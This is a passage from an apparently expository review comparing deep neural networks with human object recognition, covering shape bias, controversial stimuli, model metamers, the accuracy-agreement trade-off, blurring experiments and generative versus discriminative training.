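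Golan and colleagues also call the contrast between benchmarks and controlled experiments a "false dichotomy", because both test a model's predictions against data. A controlled experiment answers a precise question, but its design reflects the researcher's theory and may leave out what makes everyday vision difficult. A large collection of natural pictures covers more of that difficulty but may not show which mechanism produced the result.

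In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos argue that a model needs to both predict and explain. They distrust explanations that predict nothing and think prediction alone adds nothing to understanding. They also object to singling out networks. For many of the effects on the critics' list, no other model that takes images as input succeeds either, and a network trained only to label still photographs had little chance of learning them. In *Going after the bigger picture* (2023), Op de Beeck and Bracci see networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study the mind as a whole while still paying attention to individual effects.

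The critics answered that they had never proposed giving up networks and that further work on them was the first of four approaches they had recommended. They refused to require that models of vision be able to process photographs. Some older models handle only simple line drawings, yet they explain why people are so sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. The critics also complained that hardly any commentaries had dealt with correlated cues. Golan and colleagues had praised the discoveries that networks rely on texture and are vulnerable to adversarial images, because these discoveries led to better networks. The critics pointed out that both came from controlled experiments with unnatural pictures.

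This last point is a good one, and none of the replies removes the problem of correlated cues. But solving it does not always take new data. Comparing the model-vs-human answers on photographs with those on sketches is a controlled experiment, although averaging over everything turns the same data into an uncontrolled benchmark. A network that gives the same answers as people on natural photographs does behave like people on those photographs, whatever cue it uses. The argument undermines only the inference that it will also do so elsewhere.

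### Shape against texture

The best-known controlled test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made the pictures with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and repaints it with the surface of another. One picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a network trained on ordinary photographs called it an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its three most likely answers.

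Shape bias summarises many such decisions. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that name the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that name the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People's shape bias is about 0.96. In 2019, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 0.22, so it chose texture almost four times as often as shape. In 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which Dehghani and colleagues had trained on about four billion images, reached 0.87. Wichmann and colleagues wrote that same year that some networks had a shape bias similar to people's. In 2024, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator that they had turned into a classifier. The networks of 2019 and many of their successors therefore strongly prefer texture, but not all networks do.

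The formula leaves out every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. This matters even for people. In the 2020 experiments on error consistency, ten people named the shape in 62% to 86% of such pictures, although they hardly ever chose the texture. The following made-up results for 100 pictures show what the omission can do:

| | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names neither | Shape bias |
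|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75 | 3 | 22 | 0.96 |
| Network A | 18 | 64 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Network B | 24 | 1 | 75 | 0.96 |

Network B has the same shape bias as the person, but it names the shape in fewer than a quarter of the pictures. Its score is based on only 25 answers and doesn't show what the other 75 were. Researchers who report shape bias should therefore also report how many answers they used to calculate it.

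A network with a high shape bias may still use different shape information from people. In 2018, Baker and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes, which contain no texture. They roughened the outlines of some, which destroyed small details but kept the overall form. They rearranged the parts of others, which kept many details but destroyed the overall form. The networks recognised the rearranged silhouettes better than the rough ones, while people did the opposite. A network might therefore call the cat with elephant skin a cat because of the curve of an ear, while a person would rely on the animal's overall form.

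A network that prefers shape over texture may not prefer shape over other cues. Malhotra and colleagues (2022) taught people and networks to sort invented objects that differed in shape and in one other feature, such as the colour of a segment or the position of a patch. Either was enough to identify the category. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all, whereas networks relied on the other feature. Networks did this even after training had given them a shape bias, and even when the researchers allowed only the last of such a network's 50 layers to change.

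Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference between people and networks does not come only from what each has seen before. The result is less decisive, because a few kinds of training picture are a poor substitute for a childhood of handling objects. It does show that shape bias measures a choice between two cues in one kind of picture. Changing a network's training or design can raise this bias, and blurring the pictures can alter it, without making the network prefer shape in every situation.

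### Effects from the psychology of vision

Psychologists have collected many other effects that a model of human vision should reproduce. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) looked for 13 of them in networks that had never been trained on the relevant tasks.

The researchers restated each effect as a comparison of distances between pictures. People quickly find a picture among copies of another when the two look very different, so one divided by the search time could often serve as the distance for people. For a network, the distance was the difference between its internal responses to the two pictures.

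Take the finding that people notice the forest before the trees. A picture might show a large circle made of small squares. If $d_{\text{global}}$ is the average distance between pictures that differ only in the large shape, and $d_{\text{local}}$ the average distance between pictures that differ only in the small ones, the index is

$$\frac{d_{\text{global}} - d_{\text{local}}}{d_{\text{global}} + d_{\text{local}}}$$

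Distances of 3 and 2 give an index of 0.2, which is positive, as in people. Distances of 2 and 3 give −0.2, which means the small shapes matter more.

Nine of the 13 effects concern what people see. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present if it appeared in a network's last layer. Their main network was VGG-16, which they tested after training and with random connection strengths. They also tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet. All five networks were trained on ImageNet.

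| Effect in people | Untrained VGG-16 | Five trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down eyes and mouth look grotesque in an upright face but not in an inverted one (the Thatcher effect) | No | GoogLeNet only |
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than top-bottom ones | No | All |
| Objects are harder to name in unlikely surroundings | No | All |
| A difference in length counts in proportion to the lengths (Weber's law) | No | All |
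| The large shape stands out more than the small ones | Yes | None |
| Drawings that suggest different solid shapes look more different than flat patterns with the same change | No | None |
| A partly covered object looks similar to the same object uncovered | No | None |
| It makes little difference which of two overlapping objects is in front | No | None |
| An object cut at its natural joints looks more like the whole than one cut elsewhere | No | None |

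The networks reproduced effects that depend on which things occur together or how often, but not those that depend on depth, parts and overall form. The Thatcher effect fits this pattern, since it was strong in a version of VGG-16 trained on faces, which are nearly always upright. The preference for the large shape is an odd case because the untrained network had it and training removed it. The researchers suspect that learning to tell many similar breeds of dog apart makes small details more important.

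Bowers and colleagues doubt that the successes mean much. Both people and networks see far more left-right reversals than upside-down objects, so almost any system that learns might confuse mirror images. The networks followed Weber's law for line length but not for brightness. Unlikely surroundings also affected the networks more than people. When an object such as a hatchet appeared in a supermarket instead of a forest, VGG-16's first-guess accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, while people's accuracy had fallen by 13 or 14 points in two earlier studies.

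The other four effects come from recordings of neurons in monkeys, and one of them shows how a model can pass a test without having the property being tested. A neuron in the inferior temporal cortex responds to several objects at once with roughly the average of its responses to each, so its response to two objects is about half the sum of its separate responses. The untrained network had a ratio of exactly one half, while the trained one came fairly close, with 0.60. But the untrained network responded almost identically to every picture, with a correlation of 0.98 between its responses. If a unit's response is 10 to a cup, 10 to a shoe and 10 to both together, the ratio is one half whether or not the unit averages anything. Jacob and colleagues therefore did not count the untrained network's match as a success.

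Except for the test with unlikely surroundings, these comparisons measure the networks' internal responses rather than their answers. They suggest where a network's behaviour would differ from people's, for example in a search for a half-covered square, but a network that labels photographs never performs such a search. Jacob and colleagues also limit their conclusions to networks that pass signals in one direction and are trained to recognise objects. The failures therefore cannot be assumed to apply to models with other training, such as those that learn from video or text.

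### Pictures that divide two models

A controlled experiment requires the researcher to know which cue to vary. In the task with closed outlines, for instance, researchers might never have thought to test short line segments. A *controversial stimulus* can reveal a difference between a model and people without such a guess. A computer searches for a picture that two models confidently place in different categories, and people then say which category it belongs to. Each person's answer can match at most one of the models' answers.

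Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, state the aim of the search as a quantity to minimise. If the first model should see category $A$ in picture $x$ and the second should see category $B$, it is

$$L(x) = -\ln p_1(A \mid x) - \ln p_2(B \mid x)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to these categories. If both are 0.9, $L$ is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other only 0.1, it is about 2.31. The search can therefore succeed only with a picture that makes both models confident.

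Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte first used the method in 2020, on handwritten digits and very small photographs. They included networks with *adversarial training*, which learn to label a picture correctly even after someone has altered it slightly to mislead them. When one of these networks and an ordinary one labelled a picture differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But when two adversarially trained networks gave different labels, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture, so their answers were weak evidence of where they place the boundary between categories.

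Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by searching only pictures made by BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. In each round they generated 22 pictures, ran both models on them, and moved towards the numbers that gave the lowest $L$. They repeated this for up to 500 rounds. The pictures don't always look natural, but all of them contain something like an object.

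The study used four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), which form six pairs. The categories were eight ImageNet classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car, so there were 56 ways to assign a different category to each model in a pair. With three pictures for every combination, there were $6 \cdot 56 \cdot 3 = 1{,}008$ pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them online, without a time limit, so every picture received ten judgements. For each picture, they chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

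| Predictor of a person's choice | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Made to divide it from another model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four models | Made to divide two other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further models, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another participant, on average | All | 81.3% |

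A coin toss would match people's answers 50% of the time, so the four models did no better than chance on the pictures that targeted them. Unclear pictures don't explain this, because the models matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time where all ten people gave the same answer, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time on choices that people called certain. When Reznik and colleagues also took account of how strongly the models' and people's responses favoured one category, they found a weak correspondence for the two convolutional networks and no statistically reliable one for the transformers.

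The finding is that none of the four models stood out as closer to people than the others. Their average agreement with people had to be about 50% whatever people answered. This is because the two targeted models always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The design doesn't determine how the models share this agreement. If one of them had separated the categories as people do, it could have reached about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated participants whose choices followed one of the models. That model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

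The 17 further models are better evidence of a general gap, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures and nothing in the design held their average at 50%. All were adversarially trained and ranked among the most resistant ImageNet networks. Their agreement with people was about 17 points above chance, compared with about 31 points for agreement between two people. Larger or more resistant models were not reliably closer to people, although with only 17 models the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

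The comparison still favours people because the pictures came from a search for disagreements between networks. The 17 models agreed with one another on only 67.2% of them, and nobody has searched for pictures that divide people to the same extent. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may also have hidden weaknesses, which are hard to find because an experimenter can't show one person thousands of candidate pictures. The 14-point gap was measured on pictures that are difficult for this kind of network, and it could be smaller on other pictures.

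*Model metamers* test the opposite case, in which a model treats two different things as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated pictures and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural example did. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should have recognised the generated versions too. They often could not recognise the versions made from later layers at all. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not. The four models' better results on pictures made for other models also suggest this.

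### What failures on artificial pictures show

People rarely, if ever, see a metamer or a cat with elephant skin outside an experiment. Someone who thinks that psychologists should test vision on natural tasks can therefore object that failures on such images don't show how a network performs in ordinary use. Jacob and colleagues reply that the pictures are just as unnatural for people, who still respond sensibly, often without having seen anything similar before. This is a good reply if the question is whether a network resembles people. On the strict criterion, a human-like model has to match people on every set of images that they would regard as the same task. The participants in the 2026 study mostly agreed with one another and were often certain, so they probably regarded many of the pictures as part of the same task.

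The answer is less convincing as a guide to how often a network will surprise its users, because an artificial picture proves that a disagreement exists but doesn't show how common it is. Reznik and colleagues ran 2,688 searches to get their pictures, and each search could generate up to 11,000 candidates, for a maximum of about 30 million. The 50% agreement on the resulting pictures therefore doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary photographs. Tests of 204 ImageNet models also showed that success on artificial pictures doesn't reliably carry over to other pictures.

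How often a preference for one cue changes a network's answers depends on how often cues conflict in the images it is used on. If shape and texture point to different categories in one everyday photograph out of a thousand, a preference for the wrong one can change at most one answer in a thousand. It could change many more in a shop that sells leopard-print sofas. Conflicts between an object and its background are probably more common than conflicts between shape and texture. Bowers and colleagues cite a study in which networks failed to identify an elephant that researchers had placed in a picture of a living room, whereas people have little trouble recognising an object in an unexpected setting.

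Failures that rarely occur by chance matter more when someone is looking for them, for example to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter. The search that Reznik and colleagues used needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so it also works on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret.

For ordinary use, the artificial pictures are most useful as a guide to which natural ones to collect. Once an experiment shows that a network relies on background or texture, a researcher can collect real photographs in which that cue is misleading, compare the network's answers with people's, and measure how common such photographs are where the network will be used.

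## The trade-off between accuracy and agreement

If networks beat people by using background or texture, making them more accurate might make them less human-like. Researchers often call this a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people, but the phrase can stand for three different claims:

- The *arithmetical* claim is that a system that makes fewer errors than people can't share all of theirs.
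- The *empirical* claim is that networks' agreement with people fell as their accuracy improved.
- The *causal* claim is that a system can beat people only by using cues that people don't use.

The arithmetical claim is true. If a person gets 72 of 100 photographs right and a network gets 90 right, the network must be right on at least 18 that the person misses. The empirical claim is about the networks researchers have built so far, so it may not hold for future ones. The causal claim is the broadest, because it would apply to every system that is more accurate than people, whatever its design.

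### The best possible agreement at each accuracy

Wolff and colleagues calculated the *accuracy-agreement frontier* for the model-vs-human benchmark, which is the best agreement with people that any set of answers could reach at each level of accuracy. They measured agreement by error consistency, so only the pattern of right and wrong answers matters. Trying every pattern is impossible, since 160 images already allow about $10^{48}$, but rearranging the formula for kappa makes it unnecessary.

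Let $p$ be the system's accuracy, $q_j$ the accuracy of person $j$, and $r_j$ the share of images that both get right. Both are then wrong on a share $1 - p - q_j + r_j$, so the observed agreement is $1 - p - q_j + 2r_j$. The agreement expected by chance is $1 - p - q_j + 2pq_j$. Kappa becomes

$$\kappa_j = \frac{2(r_j - p q_j)}{p + q_j - 2 p q_j}$$

Now fix the number of images that the system gets right. This fixes $p$, and with it the denominator. Only the numerator still depends on which images they are, and each image adds its own separate amount to it. Write $T_{ji} = 1$ if person $j$ gets image $i$ right and 0 if not. A correct answer on image $i$ then changes the average kappa in proportion to the weight

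$$w_i = \sum_j \frac{T_{ji} - q_j}{p + q_j - 2 p q_j}$$

The best pattern with $k$ correct answers is therefore right on the $k$ images with the highest weights and wrong on the rest. For 160 images, repeating this for every $k$ from 0 to 160 takes 161 calculations. Wolff and colleagues credit the language model GPT-5 Pro with deriving both formulas, which they then checked.

In the earlier example with ten images, person A missed images 1 and 2, and person B missed images 2 and 3. Both have an accuracy of 0.8, so an image gains 0.2 for each person who got it right and loses 0.8 for each who missed it. (The denominator is the same for both people, so it doesn't affect the order.) Images 4 to 10 score 0.4, images 1 and 3 score −0.6, and image 2 scores −1.6. The system should therefore get images 4 to 10 right first, then 1 and 3, and image 2 last.

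| Images right | Images missed | Average kappa with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 and one other | 0.55 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 2, and either 1 or 3 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 10 | None | 0 |

Agreement is highest at an accuracy of 70%, which is lower than either person's accuracy. The pattern with six correct answers is not on the frontier, because the pattern with seven has both higher accuracy and higher agreement. Above 70%, each gain in accuracy reduces agreement, and the last gain reduces it to zero.

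For the whole benchmark, Wolff and colleagues found the best possible combinations of accuracy and kappa separately for each strength of each alteration. They then combined these results step by step, discarding any combination that was no better than another in either accuracy or kappa. The highest possible kappa is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. The average person has a kappa of 0.43 with other people and an accuracy of 0.72. As accuracy approaches 1, the highest possible kappa falls to 0.

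Existing networks are far below this frontier. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, has an accuracy of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.26. Compared with a person who gets 72% right, a network that gets 80% right could reach a kappa of at most 0.78, while one that gets 95% right could reach only 0.24. These figures are a rough guide, because the benchmark averages over many conditions and the limit is tighter wherever a network's accuracy is further from people's. But they suggest that the limit accuracy places on kappa explains little of the gap at 80% accuracy, although it would explain most of it for a nearly perfect network.

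### Did agreement fall as networks improved?

The empirical claim became prominent through *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, in which Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of a picture matter to people and to 84 networks trained on ImageNet. The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, while a partner tries to name it. The researchers treated pixels that players uncovered more often as more important. For each network, they calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect its output.

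They then correlated the two maps for each photograph. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated at 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by this value. DenseNet121 agreed most with people, at 38% of the human level, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to agree less. A ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the study, at 85.8%, but only 22% agreement. BagNet-33, the network that looks at small patches, had the same agreement with 63% accuracy.

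Even the best of these scores are low. People tend to click near the middle of a picture, and a single map of where they click on average, used for every photograph, agreed with them at least as well as half of the networks did.

In ClickMe, the partner that names the object is a network, VGG16, so players may have learned to uncover what helps VGG16 instead of what would help a person. Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 photographs from Clicktionary, a similar game between two people, and again found that agreement fell as accuracy rose.

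Two observers can also look at the same parts of a picture and use them differently. In a third test, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels for people and for networks. BagNet-33 was the most similar to people, and more accurate networks were generally less similar. This test is the most relevant to human-like behaviour because it compares answers, whereas the maps concern the reasons for them.

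The arithmetical claim can't explain why agreement on maps has fallen, because maps have no correct answer on which a network could outscore people. Fel and colleagues consider two other explanations. Networks may have become better than people at recognising objects, or they may have become better at exploiting shortcuts and mistaken labels in ImageNet. The causal claim would be relevant only to the first explanation.

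Their networks date from 2022 or earlier. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), two members of the team returned to the question with hundreds of networks from a public library. They measured accuracy using the corrected labels from the earlier study in which five people learned the thousand ImageNet categories. 111 networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. The network that agreed most with the ClickMe maps was a version of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one.

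The researchers found a similar rise and fall in two sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. In one set, networks predicted the recordings better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then gradually worse as it rose further. In the other, EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on ImageNet, predicted the recordings no better than a small network from 2019. These results are evidence about how closely networks resemble the brain internally, not about their behaviour.

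Linsley and colleagues also found that, among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were each associated with better predictions of brain activity. Among the more accurate networks, none of the features they examined, including size, type of design and training data, made a reliable difference. This fits the view that accuracy and resemblance to the brain have become unrelated at least as well as it fits the view that greater accuracy now reduces the resemblance.

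*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) measured how closely vision transformers agree with people's ratings of distorted pictures. Larger models, longer training and stronger *data augmentation* (altering the training pictures to add variety) all reduced agreement, although they usually improve classification.

Errors show a different trend. Linsley and colleagues themselves cite studies in which networks' errors became more like people's as accuracy increased. On the model-vs-human benchmark, the highest published kappa rose from 0.26 for ViT-22B to 0.31 for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, and has risen again since. Xu and colleagues found that on moderately difficult pictures, several models gave the same wrong answer as a person nearly as often as other people did. In the odd-one-out task, ImageNet accuracy had no noticeable effect on agreement with people.

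The empirical claim therefore holds for only some measures. Agreement fell for maps of important regions, predictions of brain recordings and ratings of distorted pictures, but not for errors in naming objects, the most direct measure of human-like behaviour considered here. These studies mostly tested networks built to classify pictures, so they are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

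### Taking fine detail away

A correlation between accuracy and agreement can't establish the causal claim, because networks that differ in accuracy also differ in many other ways. A better test is to remove a cue from a network and see whether it becomes both less accurate and more human-like. Wolff and colleagues did this by blurring the pictures.

They used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a publicly available relative of CLIP, without further training. They blurred each picture before giving it to the model, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This acts as a *low-pass filter*, which removes fine detail and keeps the coarse layout. The people in the comparison had seen the pictures without this extra blur.

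| | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Blurring removed more than half of the gap in kappa between OpenCLIP and people, but lowered the model's accuracy by six percentage points, to exactly the human level. Kappa could have risen only because the two accuracies became equal, which raises its maximum possible value.

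We can see why this isn't enough if we treat the benchmark averages as results on a single set of 100 photographs, of which the person misses 28. Before blurring, the model misses 22, and a kappa of 0.28 means that it shares about 11 of these errors with the person. After blurring, it misses 28, and a kappa of 0.37 means that they share about 15. Blurring therefore raised the model's errors by six and the shared errors by about four, so it made the model fail largely where people fail. If the extra errors had fallen at random on photographs that the model used to get right, only about one would have been shared, and kappa would have dropped to 0.24.

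Wolff and colleagues also blurred pictures for several other versions of OpenCLIP and for older networks such as ResNet-101 and Noisy Student. In most cases, kappa rose with a little blur and fell with too much. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail greatly reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy and left it with a low kappa, so not every kind of damage to the picture raises kappa.

The researchers also used a computer to search for the filter that brought the model's pattern of right and wrong answers as close as possible to people's. The search adjusted how much of each level of detail the filter let through in every direction. The result was again a low-pass filter, with a kappa of 0.38. However, the filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They limited the risk of overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth,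 but its small advantage over ordinary blur may still be due to the fitting.

Their explanation is that people couldn't use the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur the image, and the first stages of visual processing reduce some details further. How much contrast a person needs to see a pattern depends on how fine the pattern is and how long it is visible. Vision scientists describe this with the *contrast sensitivity function*, which they measure using striped patterns. When pictures are shown for 200 milliseconds, as in the benchmark, people are relatively insensitive to fine patterns.

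Wolff and colleagues calculated this function for the benchmark's viewing conditions and compared it with blurs of different strengths. The closest match was a blur about 2.5 pixels wide, which had also given the highest kappa. When they filtered the pictures with the contrast sensitivity function itself, they got a kappa of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This supports their explanation well, because the function came from experiments with striped patterns in 1979, not from the benchmark.

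The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the causal claim. Part of OpenCLIP's advantage over people came from detail that people could hardly see in a fifth of a second. When blurring removed that detail, the advantage disappeared and OpenCLIP's errors became more human-like. In Firestone's terms, the blur gave the network a human limitation and made the comparison fairer. It may be the wrong limitation for longer viewing, when people can see finer detail and move their eyes. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make too few errors for kappa to be useful.

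They draw a much stronger conclusion, that a machine with superhuman accuracy is "bound to use features that humans do not use". This doesn't follow, because people also make mistakes when they lose concentration or press the wrong button. A system that used only the cues people use, but without these lapses, would be more accurate than people.

The ten images provide another counterexample. A system that misses only image 2 is more accurate than A and B, and it agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. Such a system could follow A and B where they agree and give the correct answer where only one of them finds it. At least one of them also gives each of its correct answers, so it needs no cues beyond those A and B have. In practice, it would need a way to identify which person is right when they disagree, but with many people a majority vote often achieves nearly the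 same result.

Xu and colleagues also infer from the higher agreement among people that the cues people rely on overlap more with one another than with those that models use. This is plausible, but low agreement could also come from weighing the same cues differently.

### Imagen and generative training

The blurring experiment is also relevant to an older debate about how human vision works. Most networks in these comparisons are *discriminative*, meaning they learn only which label fits a picture. A *generative* model learns what pictures are like well enough to produce new ones. According to some theories, the brain recognises objects using an internal generative model, which lets it compare what it expects with what arrives from the eye.

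Imagen seemed to support these theories, because its errors were the most human-like of any model at the time and it almost always chose shape over texture. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos suggested that the cause might be its generative training or the noise that this training adds to pictures.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that image size might explain Imagen's results more simply. Imagen shrinks the benchmark's pictures from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before processing them, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. When they shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP in the same way, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35, higher than Imagen's, and its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.91. OpenCLIP is discriminative, so a model doesn't need generative training to reach this level of agreement.

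The result removes most of the reason for believing that generative training caused Imagen's behaviour, since a difference in picture size is enough to produce at least as large an effect on kappa. It doesn't prove that generative training contributed nothing, which would require testing Imagen, or a model like it, on full-resolution pictures.

A cleaner comparison would change the training objective and nothing else. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models, in which one network can learn both tasks. An ordinary classifier computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each label $y$ and converts the scores into probabilities. In these models, the same scores also determine how probable the picture itself is:

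$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and one picture gets scores of 2 and 0 while another gets 5 and 3. The scores differ by 2 in both cases, so each picture has a 0.88 probability of being a cat. But the second picture's scores are three points higher, which makes the picture itself $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the first. A discriminative objective rewards only the probability of the label given the picture, while a generative objective rewards only the probability of the picture.

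The researchers mixed the two objectives using a setting $\alpha$, which ran from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative) in steps of 0.1. On each set of training pictures, they trained eleven models with the same design, one for each value of $\alpha$. They then compared the models with people on six benchmarks, including error consistency, shape bias, the ClickMe maps and the spread of human labels for small CIFAR10 pictures.

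The best match was always at an intermediate setting: about 0.3 for the ClickMe maps, 0.8 for the spread of human labels, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 elsewhere. Agreement on errors was also higher for the mixed models than for either extreme, though lower than Imagen's. The researchers point out that Imagen was trained on much more varied data and also learned from text.

One of the six benchmarks shows why it matters to hold the design constant. In an earlier study, a generative model predicted people's judgements of surface gloss better than a discriminative model did, but the two models also had different designs. With the same design, the purely discriminative model did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mix did best.

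The fact that intermediate settings won on all six benchmarks is only weak evidence in favour of mixed models. Nine of the eleven settings are intermediate, so if the winner on each benchmark were random, all six would be intermediate about 30% of the time. The purely generative model was also never trained to name objects, which puts it at a disadvantage on tasks that require naming them. The way results changed across settings is better evidence. For example, shape bias rose steadily as the generative share increased, reaching nearly 0.7 in the mixed models.

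The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the objective affects how human-like a network is, even when the resolution is the same. It has little bearing on the trade-off, because it varied the objective and not how accurate the models were compared with people. But it is a reason not to assume that a network agrees poorly with people because of its accuracy, since a different objective might have brought it closer to them with the same design and data.

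### Gaining both at once

If higher accuracy always required less human cues, training a network to use more human ones should make it less accurate. Fel and colleagues tested this with a method they call the *neural harmonizer*. During training, it penalises the network for wrong labels and also for attending to different parts of the picture from people:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert m_i^{\text{network}} - m_i^{\text{human}} \right\rVert$$

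Here $m_i$ is a map of the important regions at scale $i$, from fine to coarse, and $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count. The full formula also has a standard penalty on large connection strengths. The researchers put both maps on a common scale and compared only regions of above-average importance. For pictures without a human map, only the labels counted.

They trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, almost twice that of the best ordinary network in the study, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. The fourth network, EfficientNetB0, improved greatly in agreement but hardly at all in accuracy.

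A network trained on human maps should match such maps better, even for new photographs. The test with partly visible animals is more informative because it played no part in the training. The harmonised networks broke the general pattern in this test too, and the transformer in particular became more like people in how it turned visible pixels into decisions. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks also predict monkey brain recordings better and respond to adversarial changes more as people do.

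These results count against any general version of the empirical claim, since they show that the decline came from how developers trained networks and was not a necessary result of higher accuracy. They count less against the causal claim, because Fel and colleagues improved networks of moderate accuracy and did not show that a harmonised network could be more accurate than people. Networks may be able to gain accuracy from human cues up to the human level but need other cues to exceed it.

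AligNet improved both agreement and accuracy, and other attempts to train on human judgements have at least not harmed performance. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), AligNet's forerunner, gLocal, kept or slightly improved networks' performance on other tasks. Networks adjusted with DreamSim, another method based on human judgements of similarity, did better than unadjusted ones at counting objects, finding matching pictures and dividing a picture into its parts.

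All of these methods change a network on purpose. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked instead whether existing networks that happen to agree with people are better or worse at other things, especially *few-shot learning*, or learning a new category from a handful of examples.

Their theory treats learning as a conversation. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the canoe?", and a student uses the answers to place the object among those it already knows. If the two judge similarity differently, some of the answers are wrong from the student's point of view. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong, each one carries only

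$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, where a perfectly reliable answer carries one. With 10% wrong, $C$ is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers. With 30% wrong, it needs about 8.4 times as many, and with 50% wrong, it learns nothing. But with 90% wrong, it again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows this can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which networks learn best if they agree with people either very often or very rarely.

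Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 networks, using the six sets of similarity ratings from the 2018 study that reweighted networks' features. All the networks had trained on ImageNet. The networks that agreed most with people learned new categories best, those with average agreement did worst, and those with the lowest agreement were in between. The same order appeared in accuracy on three sets of unusual pictures:

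| Pictures | Five networks with the highest agreement | Five near the average | Five with the lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other depictions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The groups are tiny and were chosen for being extreme, so the table exaggerates the strength of the pattern. Across all 491 networks, with ImageNet accuracy held constant, the correlation between accuracy on these pictures and distance from average agreement was only about 0.2. Agreement with people accounted for about 20% of the differences between networks in learning a category from a single example.

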